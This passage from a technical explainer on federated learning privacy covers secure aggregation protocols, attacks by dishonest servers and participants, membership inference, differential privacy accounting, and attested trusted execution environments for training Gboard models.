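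Two clients agree on the seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement. One client picks a secret number a and publishes gᵃ, where g is a number everyone knows, and the other does the same with b. Each raises the other's published number to the power of its own secret number, so both arrive at gᵃᵇ. The arithmetic is done in a system where nobody knows a feasible way to recover a from gᵃ, so the server can pass the published numbers between phones without learning the seed.

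### When a phone drops out

If client C loses its connection before sending anything, the masks it shared with A and B no longer cancel. The server gets 6 + 27 = 33, but A's and B's updates add up to 14. The difference of 19 is the sum of C's two masks, 71 + 48 = 119, modulo 100.

To allow for this, each client uses Shamir's secret sharing at the start to split its secret key into shares, and gives one to every other client. To split the number 7 so that any two shares recover it, a client picks a random line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 4x, and hands out the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of these points determine the line, but one point alone is consistent with every possible secret. The protocol does this modulo a large prime, and uses curves instead of lines to require more shares. When C disappears, the remaining clients send the server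 their shares of C's key. The server rebuilds the key, recomputes the two masks and corrects its total to 14.

This repair could expose C's update if C was only slow. Its message of 83 would then arrive after the server had obtained its masks, and 83 + 71 + 48 is 202, which reveals the update of 2. A dishonest server could get the same result by falsely reporting that C had dropped out. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and splits the seed for that mask into shares as well. If C's private mask is 25, it sends 8 instead of 83, and removing the pairwise masks leaves 27. For any one client, the others will help the server remove either the pairwise masks or the private one, but never both.

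The complete exchange runs as follows:

1. Each client publishes its public keys through the server.
2. Each client sends the others encrypted shares of its secret key and of its private seed.
3. Each client sends its masked update.
4. The clients that remain send the shares needed to remove the leftover masks.

To guard against a dishonest server, the clients also sign and compare the list of survivors before the last step. Otherwise the server could collect both kinds of share for C by telling some clients that C had dropped out and others that it had not.

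The number of shares needed to rebuild a secret is also the smallest number of clients whose updates the server can sum. This threshold must be more than half the clients if the server acts alone, and Bonawitz and colleagues require more than two thirds if it colludes with just under a third of them. With 300 clients, the stricter threshold is 201, so the round can still finish if 99 drop out. Even if 99 clients are working with the server, the sum includes updates from at least 102 others.

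### What it costs

With 1,024 clients and an update of about a million 16-bit numbers, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would by sending the update unmasked. Most of the increase comes from making every masked entry 26 bits long, because the sum of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers can need that many bits. This alone gives a factor of 1.63, and keys and shares account for the rest. With 16,384 clients, the factor is 3.62 for an update of the same length but 1.98 for one sixteen times longer, because the traffic in keys and shares doesn't grow with the length of the update.

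Drop-outs greatly increase the server's work because it has to regenerate the masks between each missing client and every remaining one. In a test with 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries, the server's computation took 5 seconds when every client finished, 3 minutes when 10% dropped out and 7 minutes when 30% did. Each client's computation took under 2 seconds.

Hiding the updates also makes it harder to notice when clients cheat. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a client that doubles its real values, which the server would struggle to detect from the total. Cryptographic proofs that inputs lie in the right range existed in 2017, but even one such proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol.

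### Willow and clients that send one message

The 2017 protocol makes clients wait for one another. If ten suitable phones check in each second, gathering 10,000 takes over a quarter of an hour, and some of the first may have dropped out by then. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), a Google design that appeared at the CRYPTO conference in 2025, lets each client send a single message whenever it is ready and then disconnect.

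Willow replaces the pairwise masks with a committee of decryptors, which publishes a public key in advance. Each client encrypts its update with its own fresh key, encrypts that key with the committee's public key, and sends both ciphertexts to the server. The encryption allows the server to add up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys. The committee then decrypts only the sum of the keys.

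A simplified version with the same three updates shows why this is enough. If the clients add keys of 41, 77 and 20, they send 46, 86 and 22, which sum to 54 modulo 100. The keys sum to 38 modulo 100, so the server subtracts 38 from 54 and gets 16 without learning any individual key. Willow's actual encryption lets a short key hide a long update, so the committee's work doesn't grow with the size of the model. For updates with 100,000 entries, Bell-Clark and colleagues report less than 500 kilobytes of upload and 0.4 seconds of server computation per client. They compare Willow with two earlier designs in which a client sends its data once. Flamingo needs a registry of every client's keys and a list of participants fixed in advance, and LERNA needs 2 gigabytes of communication per client.

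Summing would not protect clients if the server could ask the committee to unlock a single client's key. To prevent this when the server may be dishonest, Willow adds verifiers, who check that the locked total includes each client's key only once and confirm how many clients it covers. Clients must also prove that they know the key they are sending. Otherwise, a fake client could submit the negative of the sum of the locked keys already in the total, cancelling them and leaving only the next client's key.

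Willow therefore moves some of the trust from the server to the committee, a majority of which must be honest. Its members could be a hundred phones, a few organisations or a second company's server. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version with a lighter committee. Clients also communicate only once per sum in another protocol, *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024). *DisAgg* has a small committee of clients do the adding, to avoid what its designers consider OPA's heavy computation.

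### What the sum still reveals

The proofs for these protocols show that the server learns nothing beyond the sum, but the sum itself may reveal private information. In the keyboard model with one weight per word, a non-zero total for a rare surname shows that somebody in the cohort typed it. The total doesn't identify that person, though the surname may make it obvious who it was.

Secure aggregation gives little protection when the cohort is small. Anyone who knows that B and C sent 9 and 2 can subtract 11 from the total of 16 to find A's update. If three of four hospitals pooled their updates, they could find the fourth's in the same way. With only two clients, each could work out the other's update from the next model it received.

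A dishonest server can fill a large cohort with fake clients, so that the total contains few real updates. If B and C are fake and both send zero, the total of 5 is A's update. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* that the server usually chooses who takes part in each round, so it can group one real client with fakes. Google researchers once added 189 fake devices to live Gboard training for a research project, which shows that an operator can do this in practice. The attack would also need very few people, and Boenisch and colleagues cite research that two or three employees are generally enough to approve a change to a company's code. An attack limited to a few rounds would still leave a useful model at the end.

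The 2017 protocol relies on a public registry of keys to keep the server from creating fake clients. Without one, the server could substitute its own keys during the exchange and pose as all the other clients. A registry helps only if someone other than the server's operator decides which devices may join it. Willow doesn't require a registry of clients, and Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge that fake clients remain possible.

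The server may also be able to isolate one client's update by comparing rounds. If the updates from A, B and C add up to 16, and the next round, without A, adds up to 11, then A's update was 5, provided that B's and C's updates haven't changed. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) points out that the usual proofs cover only one round at a time. It proposes choosing participants so that the server can never isolate a group smaller than a set size. For example, if A and B only take part together, the server can't separate their updates by subtracting one total from another.

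In 2021, Lam and colleagues built an attack that uses repeated training rounds. It works only if clients train on the same data every time, the server keeps sending the same model, and side information about who took part is available. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, judged it inapplicable to large phone fleets, where most people take part at most once. Hospitals that train on the same patients in every round come much closer to meeting these conditions.

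### A model chosen to make one person stand out

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the server still supplies the model that clients use to compute them. A dishonest server can therefore influence the updates being summed without breaking any cryptography.

One attack uses a fully connected layer, where dividing one gradient by another recovers an input if only one example contributed to them. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) added a layer that sorts examples by a simple property, such as the brightness of an image. Each output responds only to images above a certain brightness threshold. Subtracting the gradients at two neighbouring outputs cancels every image except those whose brightness lies between the two thresholds. If there is only one such image, the division returns an exact copy. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the sum of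 many clients' updates has the same form as the gradient of one large batch.

With 128 brightness levels, the attack recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly. When the batch was split into eight local steps, about 70% of the images were still identifiable. A variant that targets a single image and makes the model about 1% larger recovered one photograph from an aggregate of 16,384, clearly enough to read a number plate. Fowl and colleagues calculate that an attacker who picks the right brightness range can expect to recover one image from every four aggregates, however large they are. The server still doesn't know whose image it has, unless the content reveals it.

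In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) obtained a similar effect by changing only the weights of an existing network, so that each output tends to respond to a single example. From one client's update on 100 examples, sent without secure aggregation, they recovered more than half of the ImageNet photographs and more than 65% of film reviews with no errors. In 2023 they combined the altered weights with fake clients and reconstructed images and text despite secure aggregation and added noise.

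Pasquini and colleagues found a way to isolate a chosen client without using fake clients. The server sends the normal model to A, and sends B and C a model whose internal units are permanently switched off, so their gradients are zero whatever their data. The total is then A's update alone. This works with any number of clients, but it only gives the server a single update again, which may or may not be enough to reconstruct A's data.

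A less conspicuous version of the attack alters as few as two weights and reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular photograph is in A's batch. The other clients' models produce zeros for only those two weights. In tests on three collections of small images, the attack detected every target photograph that was present, and its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128. Its mistakes were mostly caused by pictures that resembled the target, which might interest an attacker anyway.

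These attacks don't contradict the proofs, because the proofs assume that the server can't control each client's input, and in federated learning it can. According to *PriRoAgg* (2024), two later protocols presented as secure against a malicious server are, for this kind of reason, in effect secure only against an honest-but-curious one.

### Which replies work

Each defense stops some of these attacks but not others. In the table, "Limits the leak" means that noise restricts what the server can learn, to a degree that depends on the amount of noise.

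| Reply | Fake clients | One altered model sent to everyone | Different models sent to different clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cohort size | No | No | No |
| Key registry outside the operator's control | Yes, if it keeps fakes out | No | No |
| Check that all clients have the same model | No | No | Yes |
| Inspection of the client software | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
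| Noise divided among the clients | No | Limits the leak | Limits the leak |
| Full noise from every client | Limits the leak | Limits the leak | Limits the leak |

A minimum cohort size provably stops a server from adding up updates from too few clients or lying about drop-outs. But the proof covers only which updates enter the sum, so it doesn't protect against a model that makes one image stand out among 16,384, or one that reduces every client's update to zero except the target's.

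Pasquini and colleagues proposed two ways to check that clients have the same model. Clients can exchange signed fingerprints of the model they received and stop if any differ, which takes an extra round of messages. Alternatively, each pair can compute its mask from both the shared secret and the model. If the server sends one model to A and another to B and C, A still adds 30 and 71, but B might subtract 64 instead of 30, and C might subtract 12 instead of 71. Even if the server forces the updates of B and C to zero, the total is 5 + 101 − 76 = 30, from which it can learn nothing about the 5.

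They argued for these checks without testing them, but the reasoning is sound if the clients can trust the registry of keys. The second check needs no extra round, but it doesn't carry over directly to Willow, which has no pairwise masks. Any such check is awkward in systems that deliberately combine updates from different versions of the model. Neither check stops a server that sends the same harmful model to everyone. A simpler rule, that clients refuse to send all-zero updates, would catch the crude attack but miss the one that alters two weights, since ordinary updates contain many zeros.

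Inspecting the client software can confirm that a phone applies the masks, the minimum cohort size and the model check. Bonawitz and colleagues suggested in 2016 that outsiders audit the small piece of code that handles the key exchange, or that trusted hardware attest to it. But the harmful part of these attacks is in the model, which the phone receives as data, and correctly working software will still train on it.

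Inspecting the model itself is harder, and the researchers disagree about how hard. Boenisch and colleagues consider the brightness layer easy to detect because it repeats the same row of weights. Fowl and colleagues reply that a server could shuffle the rows, mix in random ones, and leave the layer inactive until the attack. Shuffled rows are still identical, so a program that looks for repeats should find the layer if it checks the model in every round. It would probably miss the less regular weights that Boenisch and colleagues designed to avoid detection.

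Noise is the only defense that offers some protection against all of these attacks, but how well it works depends on who adds it. Noise added by the server is useless here, because a dishonest server can leave it out. If the clients each add a share of the noise, a real client is protected only by its own share when the others are fake and add none. With 100 clients adding equal, independent shares, one share is typically only a tenth the size of the total. Noise also protects some people less than others. Boenisch and colleagues found that examples producing a large gradient at a single unit remained clearer than the rest, because the usual cap limits the size of the update as a whole, not the gradient at each unit.

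If each client adds enough noise to protect itself, the privacy guarantee holds whatever the server or the other clients do. Fowl and colleagues could still see private images after adding only a small amount of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to the gradients. Boenisch and colleagues concluded that people should take part only if they trust the server or if their own device adds all the noise needed to protect them. They warned that this much noise makes the trained model noticeably worse.

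## Limiting what any one person's data can change

Secure aggregation hides the updates but not the finished model, which may contain traces of individual records. Anyone who can download the model or get predictions from it can look for those traces.

### What the finished model gives away

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to work out whether a model was trained on it. The answer can itself be sensitive. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses a blood test to predict how well a cancer treatment will work. The training data comes from cancer patients, so finding out that someone's test was used reveals that they have cancer.

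*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) tested membership inference on networks that classify small photographs. Training pushes the gradient on each training example towards zero, so the gradient tends to be smaller on images the network was trained on. The attacker knew some of the training images and used them to train a second network to detect this difference. Half of the images used to test the attack were training images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

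| What the attacker sees | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| A finished model that one owner trained | 74.3% |
| The combined models, as one of four participants | 72.2% |
| Every participant's updates, as the server | 79.2% |
| The same, after isolating one participant and manipulating its model | 87.3% |

The participant sees something close to what a server would see under secure aggregation, so hiding the updates would have removed only part of the server's advantage. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because the participants trained on the same images hundreds of times. With another network, the accuracy of a participant's attack fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five, so a fleet of thousands of phones should leak much less in this way.

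An attack's average accuracy can hide the people most at risk. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random halves of the patients in each of seven medical datasets and measured the attack's success separately for each patient. They used the AUC, here the probability that a model trained on a record gives the attacker a higher score than a model that was not. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For some patients the AUC was close to 1 even where the average was close to 0.5. On a collection of skin images, about one record in ten had an AUC of 0.95 or above with a large vision transformer, and none did with a small network. The attack needs only the model's predictions, so they conclude that federated training gives no protection against it.

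Memorisation can also cause harm without an attack. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records shifts the model's predictions on that patient's later records, including after the patient's health has changed. The predictions depend partly on the patient's identity instead of the disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

In property inference, an attacker tries to learn a fact about a set of records. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, had participants train a network to tell men from women in photographs. One participant, the attacker, tried to find out whether the people in another's batch wore sunglasses. The attacker computed updates on its own photographs, with and without sunglasses, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. With one other participant,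 the AUC was 1.0, although sunglasses had almost no correlation with gender. With about a dozen participants, the AUC on similar tasks was around 0.8, and it fell as more joined. Secure aggregation would not have stopped this, because a participant can find the combined update by subtracting one version of the model from the next.

Attacks that infer whether a text was in a language model's training data have improved quickly. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) attacks diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once. It hides the words that the original model found hardest to predict and compares how well the original and fine-tuned models restore them. A large improvement suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data. The mean AUC over six collections of text was 0.902 for one model and 0.942 for another, but only 0.609 and 0.638 without the original model for comparison.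 In federated fine-tuning, clients would normally have the original, because the server sends it to them. For models that write one word after another, the attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) identified 14.0% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. The best earlier attack identified 1.8%.

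A language model may also reproduce its training text. In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) trained a model with three billion weights across three clients. They gave it the openings of training texts and used a plagiarism detector to compare its continuations with the clients' data. In a question-answering task, 2.9% of the openings produced a match, compared with 2.2% after ordinary central training. In summarisation the figures were 0.4% and 0.6%, so federated training brought no clear reduction. Openings from one client's data sometimes produced matches with another client's. The detector counts paraphrases and shared ideas as well as exact copies, so some matches may be stock phrases.

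### One person in or out

Differential privacy compares two training runs that differ only in whether one person's data took part. Call the datasets d and d′ and the training procedure M. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from random noise that the procedure adds. If ε and δ are both zero, the person's data do not affect the probabilities. If ε is 1, including the person's data can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. A procedure that published everybody's data once in a million runs could satisfy the definition with δ = 10⁻⁶, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

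The definition makes no assumption about what the attacker knows or how the attack works. It also covers anything someone later computes from the model. What it protects depends on what "one person's data" means in the comparison.

In example-level privacy, the two datasets differ by one training example. This gives weak protection to someone who has typed the same secret a hundred times. If ε is 1 for each message, it may be as high as 100 for all of them together. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses user-level privacy, in which the datasets differ by everything one user contributed. This suits federated learning well, because each client already combines its data into one update per round.

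Knolle and colleagues trained medical models with example-level privacy at ε = 1. For some patients, the attack did better than that guarantee would allow for a single record. The guarantee still held, but it covered only one record, and these patients had contributed several.

In phone systems, "user" usually means device, so somebody with two phones counts as two users. Defining a user is harder when the clients are institutions. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* that one patient may have records at several hospitals. Example-level privacy protects too little of that patient's data, while client-level privacy hides an entire hospital, which takes far more noise than hiding a patient. In their tests on handwriting, attacks identified who had contributed about as easily from the federated model as from a model trained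 on pooled data.

### Clip, add up, add noise

The private version of federated averaging that McMahan and colleagues described in 2017 adds two operations to each round. Clients train as usual, and then:

1. Each client measures the length of its update Δ and shrinks it if it exceeds a cap S, sending Δ × min(1, S/‖Δ‖).
2. The server adds up the clipped updates.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the total, with standard deviation zS, where z is the noise multiplier.
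4. It divides by the expected number of clients, because dividing by the actual number would let each person affect the result in a second way.

In the sleep example, the three phones changed the weight by −3, −1.5 and −0.75. With a cap of 1 and equal weighting, they send −1, −1 and −0.75, for a total of −2.75. No phone can move the total by more than 1. If z is 1, the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, which is large compared with a total of −2.75.

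The noise matters less with more clients. Google has used z = 7 with 6,500 phones per round, so the noise in the average is 7/6,500 of the cap, or about 0.1%. With four hospitals and the same z, the noise would be 1.75 times the cap and would swamp every update. Melis and colleagues tried client-level privacy with up to 30 participants, and their model never learned its task.

A low cap distorts the updates of unusual clients, and a high one requires more noise. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a fixed cap more reliable than one the system adjusted during training. The adjustable cap worked for British English but left a German model making no progress for its first 1,000 rounds.

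With a large enough population, more computation can make up for the accuracy lost to privacy protection. Using data from 763,430 users, McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word model with a privacy guarantee of ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹ that matched the 17.5% accuracy of their ordinary model. Training it took an average of 5,000 users per round instead of 100, and about 60 times the computation.

Engineers often track the loss over many rounds with zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which uses a single number, ρ. For one addition of Gaussian noise,

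ρ = S² / (2σ²) = 1 / (2z²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise in each round is independent, the values of ρ add up. At z = 7, taking part once costs about 0.01 and taking part 20 times costs about 0.2.

### Who adds the noise

The same noise multiplier gives very different results depending on who applies it. The table assumes 6,500 clients and z = 7.

| Who adds the noise | Whom a client must trust | Noise in the average, as a fraction of the cap |
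|---|---|---|
| Every client adds the full amount | Nobody else | 0.087 |
| Every client adds a share | The aggregation protocol, and enough other clients to add their shares | 0.0011 |
| The server adds it to the total | The server | 0.0011 |

When every client adds the full amount of noise, the average is about 80 times noisier than when the server adds it. Matching the server's noise level would take about 42 million clients in a round.

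Sharing out the noise seems to combine the advantages of both approaches, and Google tried it for a model that selects text on Android. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, and that Google relied on tests for memorised text instead. The most accurate methods need either a random choice of clients or a record of the noise from earlier rounds, and both are difficult to arrange among phones that are only sometimes available.

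Google therefore has the server add the noise for its keyboard models. Xu and colleagues combined this with secure aggregation for two models. The server still saw each exact total before adding noise, and the formal guarantee covers only what comes out after the noise is added. Secure aggregation also requires rounding, which can push an update that was just under the cap over it. Each phone therefore repeats its random rounding until the result is within a slightly larger limit, and the privacy calculation uses that limit.

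### Why phones moved to correlated noise

The 2017 method gets much of its privacy from choosing users at random. If a person takes part in few rounds and nobody knows which, each round's result is weaker evidence about them, so the server can add less noise. But phones check in when they are idle and charging. If a round needs 1,000 phones and only 1,000 are available, all of them take part, so the selection isn't random.

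Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, used DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) to avoid the problem. The current model depends on the running total of all the updates so far, so the noise left in that total matters more than the noise in any one update. The server can therefore add noise in one round and remove some of it later.

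For example, suppose the server draws independent random numbers Z₁ and Z₂, with equal variance, for two rounds. It adds Z₁ to the first update and Z₂ − ½Z₁ to the second. The noise in the running total is then ½Z₁ + Z₂, which has 1.25 times the variance of a single draw. Adding Z₁ to the first update and Z₂ to the second would have given twice the variance of a single draw.

Reducing the total noise this way exposes more of the first round's data. Anyone who adds half of the first noisy update to the second cancels Z₁ and sees that data again, at half strength and masked by Z₂. The squared strengths of the two views add up to 1 + ¼ = 1.25, so the server must raise the variance of its draws by a factor of 1.25 to keep ρ the same. The total noise then has a variance of 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56, still below 2, although the model after the first round is somewhat noisier than before.

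Matrix factorisation generalises the example. Let X hold the updates from all rounds, and let A be the matrix of ones and zeros that turns them into running totals, AX. The server chooses matrices B and C with BC = A, adds independent noise Z to CX, and multiplies by B:

B(CX + Z) = AX + BZ

C determines how much one person's data can change the protected quantity CX, and therefore how large the noise Z must be. B determines how much of that noise reaches the model. In the example, the rows of C are (1, 0) and (½, 1). *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) argues mathematically for this approach.

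The original DP-FTRL used a factorisation called tree aggregation, which groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on, and adds noise once to each block's total. Over 1,024 rounds, each update falls into 11 blocks, so each block's noise needs 11 times the variance that would be enough if each update fell into only one. Any running total is the sum of at most ten blocks, so its noise variance is at most 110 times that baseline. Adding independent noise to each round instead would raise the variance to 1,024 times the baseline by the last round, giving a standard deviation about three times that of tree aggregation.

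McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, report that replacing tree aggregation with an optimised matrix cut ρ for a production language model from 0.52 to 0.24, with all other settings unchanged. Optimised matrices need a good estimate of the number of rounds before training begins, and the server may have to store noise that takes up as much space as hundreds or thousands of copies of the model. Their own version stores only about four copies' worth of noise, which fades as training goes on, and performs nearly as well.

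### How often one phone takes part

Correlated noise protects people less well if they take part again too soon. If somebody takes part in both rounds of the two-round example, their data enter CX once at strength 1 and once at strength 1½. The squares add up to 3.25 instead of 1.25, so ρ is 2.6 times what it would be if they took part in the first round alone. With independent noise, ρ would only double. When the rounds are far enough apart that the two contributions don't overlap in CX, the second adds no more to ρ than the first.

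This is easy to get wrong. In their first published analysis, Kairouz and colleagues overlooked that a person who returns can contribute more than once to the same block. They had to correct the privacy calculation and rerun three of their four sets of experiments.

On Google's system, a timer on each phone enforces a minimum gap between the training rounds it takes part in. Xu and colleagues show how the number of phones limits this gap. Measured in rounds, the gap cannot exceed the number of phones divided by the number used in each round. The number of times a phone takes part is at most about the total number of rounds divided by the gap. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, the gap is at most about 153 rounds, so a phone could take part up to 20 times in 3,000 rounds. For Spanish in Spain, they estimated 4.21 million phones, which would allow a gap of 647 rounds, but a one-day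 timer produced a gap of 313.

Larger cohorts shorten the possible gap between a device's turns in training, but they usually help overall. Raising the cohort from 500 to 6,500 devices and the noise multiplier z from 0.54 to 7 leaves the noise in the average unchanged, and Xu and colleagues found similar accuracy. The total noise masking each person's contribution, however, is 13 times as large. Starting from a model trained on public web text also helped, saving about 1,000 rounds of training on private data.

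### What rho and epsilon promise

A standard formula converts ρ to ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ln(1/δ) is 23.03, so the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) gives an ε of about 4.5 for ρ = 0.2 and about 8.0 for ρ = 0.6.

The formula slightly overestimates ε. Daly and colleagues list more than thirty Gboard models with ρ between 0.0144 and 1.86. A tighter calculation puts their ε between 0.994 and 13.69, whereas the formula would give 1.17 to 14.9.

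An ε of 4.5 overstates what an attacker can usually learn when the noise is Gaussian. It allows an outcome to become e^4.5, or about 90, times as likely because one person took part, so an attacker who began with even odds could end up 98.9% sure. Because δ is so small, though, that figure describes very rare outcomes. The attacker has to distinguish between two bell curves, one with the person's data and one without, whose centres are at most √(2ρ) standard deviations apart. The best possible guess is right with probability at most Φ(√(ρ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

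| ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Largest change in the odds, apart from δ | Best average success from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | About 90 times | 62% |
| 0.6 | 8.0 | About 3,000 times | 71% |
| 0.81 | 9.4 | Over 12,000 times | 74% |

The last column assumes that the attacker knows everybody else's data and sees every version of the model, and that the person takes part as often as the rules permit. Real attackers will usually do worse. The last row gives the privacy level of a Spanish next-word model, the first production network that Google announced with a formal guarantee. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes the model.

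Whatever the value of ρ, the guarantee doesn't hide facts about people in general. If a model learns that shift workers sleep badly, anyone can apply that to a particular shift worker, whether or not that person took part.

The guarantee also weakens for secrets that several people share. If five members of a family all type the same address, they can move the total by five times the cap. Because ρ grows with the square of that amount, a ρ of 0.2 for one person becomes 5 for the family, which is an ε of about 26. Privacy loss also adds up across models. Ten models with ρ = 0.2, all trained on the same person's typing, have a combined ρ of 2, so a company that quotes the figure for only one of them understates the user's total exposure.

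### Large epsilons, rare groups and trust in the server

Critics object that guarantees with ε near 10 are too weak to mean much. McMahan and Thakurta reply that training with even a very large ρ is a substantial step, because engineers must then limit each person's influence and can more easily tighten the guarantee later. They also note that their ρ of 0.81 was stronger than the 2.63 that the US Census chose for 2020, but this shows only that others have accepted weaker guarantees. Knolle and colleagues provide better support, having found that attacks on patients' privacy became less successful as the noise increased. At large values of ε, though, much of the assurance comes from tests like these, which cover only known attacks. A developer who relies on such a value should publish the tests along with it.

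*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) finds that differential privacy reliably reduces membership inference but can severely lower accuracy for under-represented groups. This happens because the method clips each person's update and adds noise. If seven people in a cohort share a rare condition and z, the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the clipping limit, is 7, their combined updates can at most equal one standard deviation of the noise in that round. Recruiting more people helps this group only if more of them have the condition.

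The same groups are often the most exposed without noise. Among the 1% of emergency-department records most vulnerable to attack, Knolle and colleagues found more than twice the expected share from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. They are optimistic about preserving accuracy, citing recent models that combine strong privacy with little loss of it, but they expect some trade-off to be inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Both can be true, since overall accuracy may barely change while accuracy for a small group falls sharply. A hospital that adopts differential privacy should therefore measure accuracy separately for the groups it serves.

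Any guarantee in which the server adds the noise depends on trusting the operator, who could leave the noise out. In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed running the program that adds the noise in a trusted execution environment on the server, so that a phone can check the program before uploading anything. Google did this for Gboard models in 2026.

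## Training on uploaded data inside attested servers

In Google's newest system for training Gboard models, phones upload their training data in encrypted form. Google's servers, rather than the phones, then compute the updates, combine them and add the noise. In the sleep example, phone A would send its owner's 4 hours of sleep, encrypted, instead of a change of −3. Daly and colleagues reported the system in September 2026. Because Google runs the servers, the protection depends on whether a phone can check, before it uploads anything, which programs will be able to decrypt its data.

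### How a phone checks a program on a distant server

The programs run in trusted execution environments (TEEs), which in this system are virtual machines on AMD and Intel processors. Normally the hypervisor, the software that starts and manages a virtual machine, can read everything in the machine's memory. In AMD's design, the processor encrypts that memory with keys the hypervisor never has (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*).

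Encrypted memory does not protect data if the program inside leaks it. Remote attestation gives the phone signed evidence of which program the server is running. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints computed from the software. Changing even one character of the software gives a different hash.

1. As the virtual machine starts, a security processor on the chip hashes the first software to load, the firmware, and signs the result with a key unique to that chip.
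2. Each layer of software hashes the next before starting it and adds the result to the evidence, from the firmware up to the application.
3. The application generates a pair of keys inside the TEE, and the evidence ties the public key to the hashes.
4. The phone uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
5. The phone compares the hashes with those it is prepared to accept.

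The operator carries every message between the phone and the TEE. Without the third step, the operator could pass on genuine evidence with its own public key and read whatever the phone encrypted.

A matching hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. Google therefore publishes the source code with build instructions so that anyone can compile it and check the hash. Attestation also assumes that nobody has stolen the chip's signing key. According to *SNPGuard* (2024), AMD chips derive that key from secrets stored in their fuses.

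### One upload, from the phone to the model

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the design behind the Gboard system. A phone selects the data a training task needs, then downloads a public key, the attestation evidence for that key, and an access policy listing the programs that may process the data. The public key comes from a key service, a group of TEEs that holds the decryption keys.

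Before uploading, the phone checks that a public transparency log contains both the key service's software and the policy. The log is append-only, so anyone who removed or altered an entry would leave evidence of it. Google uses Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit organisation. The operator signs a proof for each entry, which the phone can check without contacting the log. Anyone can read the log to see the complete list of what phones accept. A simpler design would give each phone a list of approved hashes, but outsiders might then have to inspect every phone to learn what phones in general accept.

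The phone encrypts its data with a fresh key and encrypts that key with the key service's public key. It also binds the policy to the encrypted upload, so nobody can substitute a looser policy later. The upload then goes into ordinary storage, where the operator can copy or delete it but not read it.

The policy contains the full text of the Python program that may use the data, along with hashes of the software that runs it. In an example from Daly and colleagues, the program stops if the privacy loss would exceed a zCDP of 0.58. When training begins, a "root" TEE running the program requests the decryption keys. The key service checks the root's attestation against the policy and releases the keys only if it matches. The root can share the work with other TEEs after checking them in the same way. The phone needs to check only the key service and the policy, and it can be off when the other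 checks happen.

The key service also keeps a record of each program's progress. Without this record, the operator could run the same training round 100 times with fresh noise and average the results, reducing the noise to a tenth. If a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206, it may resume after any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because it would then release a second noisy version of a model already published.

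Fake clients are less dangerous here than under secure aggregation. The policy requires the server to add the full noise, so each phone's privacy guarantee holds even if every other upload is fake. Google can keep part of a program secret, such as a model's design, by loading it at run time. The guarantee still holds if the secret code handles one user's data at a time and retains nothing from one user to the next, because the public code then clips each result and adds noise regardless of what the secret code did.

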